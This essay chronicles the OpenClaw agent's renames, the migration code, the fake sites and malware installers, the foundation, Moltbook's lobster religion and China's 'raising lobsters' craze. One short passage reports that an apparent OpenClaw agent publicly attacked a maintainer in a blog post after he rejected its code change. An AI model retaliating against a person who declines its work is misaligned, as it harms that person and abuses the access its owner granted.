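Steinberger said that Codex alone took about ten hours to rename the project, because he wanted to change everything and "not just on the outside". A search-and-replace command could have changed the files in seconds, but it would have broken the software.

The old name was hard to replace partly because it came in several forms. A 26 January guide to moving an installation to another computer (Clawdbot, 2026) contains four of them. The software is "Clawdbot", one of its settings is `CLAWDBOT_STATE_DIR`, the user's settings are in a folder called `.clawdbot`, and the assistant's own files are in a folder called `clawd`. Each form needs its own replacement, in the right order. A command that began by changing "clawd" to "openclaw" would turn "clawdbot" into "openclawbot", and the program would then look for a folder that doesn't exist.

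Codex also had to leave some old names in place, because an updated program can find a user's existing settings only if its code still contains the old folder's name. The repository contained two old names, since Steinberger had only recently started changing Clawdbot to Moltbot and hadn't finished.

By 31 January, the guide (OpenClaw, 2026) had the correct new settings and folders. The assistant's files had also moved from `clawd` to `workspace`, inside the main settings folder, a change that no simple replacement would have produced. But the guide described how to move "a OpenClaw install", because whoever or whatever replaced "Clawdbot" had left the "a" in front of it. That mistake was harmless, but the same kind of replacement did more damage to the project's account of its own past.

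### Three hours on 30 January

According to the lore page, the team gathered at 4am GMT on 30 January. That is 5am in Vienna, probably the same local time as the Discord session for Moltbot three days earlier. According to Willison's record, the README's title had already changed at 02:15 GMT. Both times can be right if Steinberger finished the code first and kept it on his own computer until the accounts were ready. If he had uploaded it immediately, anyone following the repository could have seen the secret name before the team secured it.

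Steinberger had wanted GitHub's staff to make all the changes there at once, but he felt he had used up his goodwill with them after the last rescue. That didn't happen, so he started with GitHub. The lore page credits a contributor called Onur with handling GitHub, which kept an exhausted Steinberger away from the page where he had renamed the wrong account. The lore page lists X next, then the npm packages and the documentation site. Another contributor, Shadow, secured a Discord invitation address and removed malware.

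The move took three hours by the project's own count. During that time, the announcement got more than 200,000 views in 90 minutes, so the team must have posted it by about 5:30am GMT, roughly halfway through. Speculators launched a token called $OPENCLAW within minutes, using artwork they had stolen 20 minutes earlier, but they did not get the accounts. Steinberger told Fridman that he "managed everything in one go" and that almost nothing went wrong.

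Luck may have played some part in that, as he was repeating an operation he had botched three days before, with the same people watching. But the plan also dealt with the mistakes he had made on 27 January. The main remaining problem was that he couldn't change the name on every service at once. Keeping the new name secret made up for this, because people couldn't set scripts to claim a name they didn't know.

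### Old names that remained

The team said in the announcement that it had written migration code, which moves a user's files to where the new version expects them. If the new version had looked only in a new, empty folder, it would have missed the assistant's memory files, and the assistant would have seemed to forget its user.

ClawDocs' *Migration Guide*, which is unofficial, describes what happens when someone installs the openclaw package:

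1. The program looks for a settings folder called `.clawdbot` or `.moltbot`.
2. It copies the settings and data into a folder called `.openclaw`.
3. It replaces the old locations with links, so that any other program that still uses them reaches the new folder.

The project had needed such code before. OpenClaw's *Doctor* (2026), a page from 6 January, explains that the repair command `clawdbot doctor` carried over settings from CLAWDIS if it found none for Clawdbot. The command is now `openclaw doctor`, and according to the current OpenClaw migration page, users should run it after moving their files to check that every part of the program uses the same folder.

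Other developers also have to support the old names. Hermes, a competing agent from Nous Research, can import a user's settings from OpenClaw. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* lists `.clawdbot` and `.moltbot` among the folders the importer detects, and `clawdbot.json` and `moltbot.json` among the settings files. This helps people who installed the software in January and never updated it.

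In October 2026, OpenClaw's official release notes, *v2026.10.1* (2026), still linked to a Discord invitation ending in "clawd", an old name. Changing the invitation would break every old link to the chat server, and apparently nobody has forced the project to change it.

Steinberger told Fridman in February that he had to hand the Clawdbot web addresses over to Anthropic and wasn't allowed to redirect visitors to the new ones. He said that from the following week, visitors to the old site would get an error page. It is unclear whether Anthropic later put anything there.

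Steinberger thought this made users less safe. Thousands of articles, videos and posts from January contained the old address. Someone who followed an old link to an error page would probably search for the name and might land on a fake site. He added that he hadn't researched trademark law much. Anthropic had a reason to refuse, since a redirect would have let a name that sounded like Claude continue advertising someone else's product. Showing a plain notice with the new name for a few months would have largely addressed both concerns.

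### Fake sites and installers

Only one thing went wrong, and the podcast's transcript is confusing about it. In the transcript, Steinberger says that trademark rules kept him from getting "OpenClaw.AI" and that someone copied the website to spread malware. He can't have meant that address, because the project's own site uses it. He more likely said Clawdbot.ai or Clawbot.ai. Malwarebytes had listed clawbot.ai among the fake addresses it found on 29 January, the day before the launch.

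The fake site Malwarebytes examined listed Steinberger as the author in its hidden data and linked to his real profiles. It also advertised the real repository's 61,500 stars and warned about fake cryptocurrency tokens. Some of its links led to the genuine documentation and others to the copy, so a visitor who tested one or two might have found nothing wrong. If Steinberger was describing the same site in February, someone had added malware to the clean copy by then.

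Malwarebytes advised developers to register likely misspellings before announcing a new name, to coordinate account changes, and to watch for copies. Steinberger was already coordinating the account changes when this advice appeared. Registering every misspelling is hardly possible, because each can have hundreds of domain endings and people who copy a site need only one that he missed.

By March, the attackers were using the new name. Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* (2026) describes fake OpenClaw installers that the security company Huntress found in GitHub repositories. Bing's AI search results led people to these repositories. The downloads contained infostealers, which copy passwords and other private data, and programs that route other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Intel 471's *OpenClaw a viral AI assistant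 and a magnet for infostealer malware* also describes look-alike websites and harmful tutorials.

TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* blames the quick name changes for the impersonation. That explanation is convincing for January but less so for March, when the name had been stable for over a month and the fake installers used the correct one. Popular software attracts fakes whatever its history, and by Intel 471's count the repository had about 265,000 stars on 5 March, more than twice as many as at the launch.

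Some of the malware didn't depend on a fake name. TechRadar describes harmful "skills", often cryptocurrency-themed add-ons that trick users into running commands. According to ClawDocs, after attackers put such add-ons on the project's own ClawHub site, the project began on 6 February to use VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every upload.

### How replacement changed the project's history

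A bulk replacement put the name OpenClaw into the lore page's account of events that happened before the name existed. The archived copy from 27 January, when the project was still called Moltbot, has the earlier wording.

| Event | Copy of 27 January | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the Discord session | Moltbot | OpenClaw |
| Name Steinberger chose at 6:14am | "moltbot" | "openclaw" |
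| Handle that bots took on X | @clawdbot | @openclaw |
| Assistant that posted the file list in December | "then Clawd" | "then OpenClaw" |
| Employer in the fake developers' profiles | Clawdbot | OpenClaw |

Some of these errors are easy to spot. The current page still includes the explanation that the winning name was chosen because molting is how lobsters grow, which is a reason to choose Moltbot but not OpenClaw. The change to the X handle is more misleading, because a reader could easily believe that bots seized @openclaw on 27 January. At that point Steinberger hadn't thought of the name, and the handle had been idle for ten years. The same page later gives 30 January as the date the team secured @openclaw.

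The page also misquotes him. His rebuke to the assistant over the file list begins with "clawd" in the January copy but with "openclaw" in the current one, a word nobody in that chat could have used. The replacement therefore changed the lobster's name as well as the software's.

The replacement didn't reach every line. The opening still tells how Clawd lived "in a Clawdbot" and became Molty, and the dates for the name Clawd are intact. Someone may have repaired these passages afterward or rewritten them to add the third name. The phrase "a OpenClaw install" in the guide of 31 January shows that the old name had been mechanically replaced in the documentation within two days of the launch, so the errors in the lore page probably date from the same time. Codex most likely made the change, but a contributor could have done it by hand. Nobody seems to have intended to rewrite the story. Replacing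 the old name everywhere is right for a program's instructions, but it introduces errors into a history, which has to keep the old names where they belong.

### Who has looked after the name since

On 14 February, two weeks after the launch, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Willison (2026) noted the same day that Steinberger planned to transfer ownership to this foundation, which would be independent.

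Dave Morin, a co-founder of the social network Path and one of the project's first sponsors, helped set up the foundation. According to This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), which introduced an interview with Morin on 3 March, Steinberger would keep control of the project's direction. The OpenClaw Foundation formally presented itself in the summer with a launch post on the OpenClaw site, which described it as an American nonprofit with charitable tax status and introduced ten full-time employees. Its chief architect is Vincent Koc, an early maintainer. On 24 November, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) listed an interview he gave for the project's first anniversary.

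The foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground where every company's models can be used. Its neutrality is open to question because OpenAI is a major donor and Steinberger, who "keeps making the calls" on the project, leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs. But the University of Michigan is the largest donor, and other companies have since joined. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). The license protects the project's neutrality better than any of these arrangements, because developers could continue the project elsewhere if OpenAI began to favor its own models.

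They would need a new name, however, because the open-source license covers the code, and the trademark owner decides who may call a product OpenClaw. The British application was in the name of Amantus Machina, and the foundation's launch post doesn't mention who owns the trademark now. Owning the OPENCLAW trademark wouldn't necessarily give anyone control over the word "claw". The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/031* (2026) lists a firm's July application to register "EnterpriseClaw" for its own AI agents.

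The project kept the name OpenClaw for its next major version. OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 and changed almost every part of the program, including its memory, security and tools for working together, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The team had set out only to make installation easier and rebuild the browser app. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that Hannes Rudolph, the community manager, titled his post about the release "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally". The project numbers its releases by date, so this version is also called v2026.8.1.

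In October, the foundation was trying to get its own internet ending, .claw. ICANN, the organization that oversees endings such as .com, had only published the applications it received and still had to evaluate them, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Foundation wins ICANN application for .claw top-level domain* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a post by Steinberger, prematurely claims that the foundation had succeeded. If ICANN approves the application, the foundation will decide who can register addresses ending in .claw, but scammers will still be able to use other endings.

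## How the lobster and molting images spread

Only one of the project's five names, Warelay, had nothing to do with lobsters. Steinberger wrote in a postscript to the OpenClaw announcement of 30 January 2026 that the mascot was still a lobster because "some things are sacred". By then other people were already using the project's lobster words, and in March local governments in China were using them for subsidy plans.

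### Molting as an explanation

The project had a lobster for two months before anyone connected its names with molting. The CLAWDIS lore page of 3 December 2025 has a space lobster, a time machine and a creed that includes the vow about typing exclamation marks safely. The Moltbot version of 27 January replaces that vow with "I shall always remember that molting is growth." It also explains the name as "growth through shedding" and calls the community the Moltiverse.

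A lobster's shell doesn't stretch, so the animal has to shed it to grow. The project treated the name Clawdbot as the old shell. With the line "New shell, same lobster soul," it told users that they still had the same program and made the new name look like a sign of success.

The molting image was partly accurate. Anthropic wrote only once the project was taking off, so growth did lead to the new name. But a lobster molts without being asked, and Steinberger had said on X that the rename wasn't his decision. The lore page mentions Anthropic's email, so the project wasn't hiding the reason, though most of the story it told was about the lobster.

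A newly molted lobster is soft and easy to eat until its new shell hardens. The project was also vulnerable while it was changing names, when thieves took its accounts, but nobody seems to have extended the molting comparison to the theft.

Steinberger hadn't needed a story like molting in early January, when he changed CLAWDIS to Clawdbot. The only reason given in the documentation was that everyone liked the new name more. Users might have seen the 27 January change as a defeat, and the molting story gave them a better way to see it. The story also let him keep the mascot, the emoji and most of the jokes on a day when he had no time to think of new ones.

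Steinberger used the molting story again three days later, when he changed the name to OpenClaw, this time without being forced to. He wrote that the lobster had "molted into its final form". Lobsters molt throughout their lives and have no final form, but the phrase is familiar from video games and cartoons, in which a character's last transformation is usually the strongest. Steinberger used it to promise that the name would stop changing.

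The project kept using the lobster in its later announcements. The blog post *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes what Steinberger wrote when he joined OpenAI in February, that "the lobster is taking over the world". The project's blog introduces the foundation with the words "The lobster grows up" and gives Steinberger's title as "Clawfather".

### A new face for Molty

On the day of the first rename, Steinberger told his assistant to "make yourself a new face" and gave it the access it needed to generate an icon. According to the Moltbot lore page, it produced more than 20 versions, including space potatoes, baby lobsters that were too cute, bartender lobsters in suspenders and a lobster modeled on the Krogan, an alien species from the *Mass Effect* video games. One picture advertised a nonexistent company called "STARCLAW SOLUTIONS".

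The lesson on the lore page is that the same prompt gives different results. Image generators typically start from random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits the description, so a second attempt starts from different noise and produces a different picture. Trying again takes little effort, but it doesn't reliably fix what was wrong with the last picture.

One request, to make the mascot "5 years older", produced a lobster with a man's face. Within minutes, crypto promoters had turned it into a meme called "Handsome Squidward vs Handsome Molty". Squidward, the sour neighbor in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, gets a chiseled face in one episode. The promoters wanted attention for their tokens, but they also spread the mascot on the day the project changed its name. The lore page lists three kinds of lobster as front-runners and doesn't name a winner.

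For the OpenClaw launch, the project turned to human contributors. The later OpenClaw lore page credits someone called ELU with the logos and a Western-style banner reading "THE CLAW IS THE LAW". William Hurley, a quantum computing entrepreneur, made pictures out of typed characters. The page's explanation of the name includes the slogan, and the team added "Yee-claw", "Claw abiding citizens" and "Clawntroversy". The words "molt" and "claw" spread much further than these jokes, which stayed mostly within the community.

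### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

The name Moltbot lasted about three days, but part of it remains in the name of Moltbook, a forum like Reddit on which only agents were supposed to post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes how the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht bought a Mac mini, installed Steinberger's software and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Schlicht and the agent built Moltbook together. It opened on 28 January, the day after the project became Moltbot, and its name evidently combines Moltbot and Facebook.

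Steinberger dropped "Molt" from his agent's name two days later, but Schlicht kept it in Moltbook's. The forum's sections are called submolts, and its users call the agents moltys or molts. Five days after Schlicht began Moltbook, it claimed 1.5 million agents, though the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. Meta bought the site in March.

The best-known thing to come out of Moltbook was a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates the religion's first post to 29 January at 20:40 UTC. The post announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets were still free. Fortune (2026) reported five tenets and a scripture called "The Book of Molt". New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* reproduces two pictures from the church's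 website. One shows a lobster floating through space, which would suit the December lore page, and the other shows a human face breaking out of a shell, which would suit the January one.

Observers disagreed about whether an agent had thought of the religion by itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the writer Scott Alexander passed on an owner's claim that his agent had founded it "while I slept", adding that this was true only if the owner was telling the truth. Alexander knew that models could produce such material because his own agent, when he asked it to take part, wrote comments much like the others. But an owner can also tell an agent what to write about, or give it the exact words, and he thought that any especially interesting post might have started that way.

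Li tried to settle such questions from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in makes the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. If an agent posts about every four hours and the gaps typically differ from that by one hour, the result is about 0.25. Li treated results below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting alone and results above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second, including the account that announced the church.

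This makes human involvement more likely, but it doesn't show what the person did. An owner who tells an agent to post about anything it likes disrupts its posting schedule just as much as one who dictates the text. Li also found that the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents, and took this as evidence that people had been keeping it going. But if the religion was a joke, its share might have fallen just as quickly without a shutdown. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. In one passage the agents under human influence return first, and in another the scheduled ones do.

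*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent was responsible for most of the posts about the religion, though others joined in and kept posting for a little while after it slowed down.

Whoever wrote the first post didn't have to invent much. The project's lore page had included "Sacred Texts" and a "Lobster's Creed" since December, and molting had been part of the creed for two days. Steinberger had also made sure the agents could find the project's documentation, and their persona templates came from Clawd, a lobster. A model with this material could easily produce a lobster church, perhaps even without being asked.

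Moltbook entertained Steinberger, who stayed up an extra hour to read it although he was tired. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it art and "the finest slop". He thought the posts varied so much because users had given their agents different characters, and he suspected that some people were telling their agents to write about the end of the world. In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, the computer scientist Cohney (2026) called the site "digital theatre".

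### "Claw" as a word for a kind of agent

In February, the "Claw" in OpenClaw became a common noun. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who popularized the term "vibe coding", wrote on X that he had bought a Mac mini to experiment with "Claws". He was reluctant to run OpenClaw but loved the concept. As he saw it, agents had added a layer on top of language models, and claws added another on top of agents to handle scheduling, memory and the coordination of tasks.

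On 21 February, 22 days after OpenClaw got its name, Willison (2026) agreed in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* that "claw" was becoming the term for the whole category. By his definition, a claw generally runs on personal hardware, communicates through messaging services, and can follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. He added that the category already had an established emoji, the lobster.

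Karpathy's examples included NanoClaw, zeroclaw, ironclaw and picoclaw, and he laughed at the prefixes. Programmers can tell what a product with such a name does because the name refers to a product they already know, and "nano" and "pico" indicate that it is smaller. Karpathy liked that NanoClaw's core was only about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for him to understand, and that it ran everything in closed-off containers by default.

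Larger companies did the same. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Moonshot released MaxClaw and Kimi Claw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February. But by May, Microsoft was testing a desktop program based on OpenClaw inside the company, in an effort called Project Lobster. The program's name, ClawPilot, combines "claw" with Copilot, Microsoft's brand for AI assistants.

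People came to use "claw" for a type of product, which was flattering for OpenClaw but not entirely good for its trademark, because a company can hardly own a generic term. The OpenClaw project let people use the word freely.

The pictures also helped at least one outsider guess what software an account was running. In February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a popular charting program, turned down a code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account then published a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile and suspected it was an OpenClaw agent, which it apparently was. The account's name probably refers to Mary J. Rathbun, a zoologist who specialized in crabs.

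### "Raising lobsters" in China

In China, the lobster became more familiar than the software's name. "Raising lobsters" is slang for setting up an AI agent and training it to do tasks or run a business. Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* traces the phrase to OpenClaw's red logo. The Chinese verb, *yang*, covers both keeping a pet and farming animals, which suits software its owner has to install, teach and keep supplied with paid tokens.

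The phrase soon spread beyond programmers. *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, a Reuters report from March, begins with Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing who was raising a lobster. Speaking at an event held by the AI company Zhipu, he said he hoped it would organize his specialist knowledge better than a chatbot could. People also called the various Chinese versions of the software lobsters, so someone raising a lobster might never have installed OpenClaw.

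On Friday 6 March, people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers from its cloud business install OpenClaw on their laptops. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, puts the crowd at nearly 1,000, including students, retirees and office workers, while Jiemian reported hundreds of developers. Tencent had a commercial interest in this, because cloud companies rent out the computers on which agents can run, and several of them also sell the models. Within weeks, five of China's largest cloud providers had adopted OpenClaw or a version of it.

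Local governments followed. The day after the Tencent event, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft of ten measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", whose founders do most of the work with AI. The draft encouraged platforms to open "Lobster Service Zones" that would install the software for free. Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* mentions subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for companies that contributed important code or built industrial add-ons.

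Wuxi's high-tech zone announced its own draft on 9 March, offering up to 5 million yuan for some projects. The two plans became known as the "Ten Lobster Policies" and the "Twelve Lobster Policies", according to *China's OpenClaw craze*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Shenzhen's Futian district named an agent for its own offices "Government Lobster".

Gordon describes Longgang's largest offer, 10 million yuan, as a grant, but Caixin Global's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026) calls it seed funding, and *OpenClaw AI mania in China* calls it equity financing. If the latter two are right, the district was offering to buy stakes in companies, which is less generous than a grant.

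Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts that published nearly identical drafts within a week. Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw, though Shanghai promoted it through a developer competition. The central government was more cautious, and that same week government agencies and state-owned companies received warnings against installing OpenClaw on work devices, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites. Engineers were meanwhile charging 500 yuan ($72) to install a "lobster" at a customer's home or office, and charging again to remove it.

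On September 1, a day after OpenClaw 2.0 reached China, the technology site TMTPost declared the lobster craze long over in an article titled *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* ("The Father of the Lobster, Stuck in the Lobster"). It reported that the project had gained about 5,900 stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week in late August. Weekly npm downloads had passed 1.5 million in mid-March and had since fallen back to their level before the craze. The article isn't reliable on every detail (it lists Moltbook as a ByteDance product), but its figures all show a decline.

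TMTPost's explanations were that OpenClaw had been hard to install and prone to crashes, that Anthropic had made it more expensive to use with Claude in April, and that large companies had released agents for office work that needed no setup. Many users moved to Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, which was gaining nearly 9,000 stars a week. Chinese users kept the verb from the lobster craze and described the move as going "from raising lobsters to raising horses". The horse is probably a pun on Hermès, because the luxury brand's Chinese name contains the character for "horse".

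### Whether the branding helped

Fridman asked Steinberger why OpenClaw had won when so many startups were building agents in 2025. "Because they all take themselves too serious," he answered. He thought it was hard to compete with someone who was only there to have fun. He cited "all the lobster stuff online" as evidence that he had made the project weird, but he then described how the agent could read and change its own code, so he wasn't giving the lobster all the credit. He had credited his public Discord bot most for the growth in early January.

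The dates rule out the strongest version of his claim. The software had a lobster name from 3 December, but a month later it still had only about 100 stars. The molting image appeared after the project had already reached roughly 60,000 stars. Neither image started the growth, though both could have sped it up by giving people something to draw, joke about and share.

The lobster probably helped most with the renames. A product that changes its name twice in four days would normally lose people who had barely heard of it, but anyone who remembered a lobster that answered WhatsApp messages could recognize it as Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw. Scammers could copy the lobster too, so it was not a reliable sign that a site was genuine.

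Such an assistant became popular that winter because the models had only just become capable enough. Willison saw the bots on Moltbook as evidence that agents had become much more powerful within a few months. But every competitor could use the same models, so timing doesn't explain why people chose this program.

OpenClaw's usefulness explains its popularity better than its mascot does. UNU argues that OpenClaw mattered because it was the first project to bring agents out of the programmer's terminal and into a messaging app. Willison thought that people wanted this kind of assistant, and he was struck by how many adopted it even though it was hard to set up. A funny mascot might persuade someone to try a program, but it is less likely to keep them trying after several failed installations. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) joked that agents now had a crustacean for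 a mascot, but he adopted the technology writer Om Malik's explanation that OpenClaw appealed to users because they owned and controlled the software.

Moltbook and the trademark dispute could explain some of the growth at the end of January. The star count nearly doubled between the first rename and the second. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) mentions both the dispute and the fake CLAWD token as sources of the project's notoriety. But Moltbook and the dispute can't explain the first 60,000 stars, and the project was already growing fast before either made the news.

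GitHub records when each user stars a repository, so a researcher could compare the hourly growth in stars with the timing of the Moltbot announcement on 27 January, the opening of Moltbook the next day and the most popular videos. This might separate the effect of Moltbook from that of earlier causes, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the dispute from that of the molting jokes, because people heard about both at the same time, often in the same post. To do that, the project would need to ask new users what had brought them, or check which links its 2 million visitors in one week had followed.

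The most direct test of the branding would be an experiment in which half the visitors to a download page see the lobster and the other half see a plain logo, with the same description of the software. The researcher could count how many in each group installed it and how many still used it a month later. Measuring continued use matters because OpenClaw kept its lobster all year and still lost much of its audience.

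Comparisons with other agents are weaker evidence, since the programs differ in more than their names. Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw in new stars without a lobster, but it was also easier to install. In China, free installation, subsidies and competition between districts encouraged adoption alongside the slang. *OpenClaw AI mania in China* quotes the writer Afra Wang as saying that local officials were racing to claim credit for "nurturing the next wave". The mascot may have influenced the name "Ten Lobster Policies", but officials would probably have done the same for a popular agent with a duller mascot.
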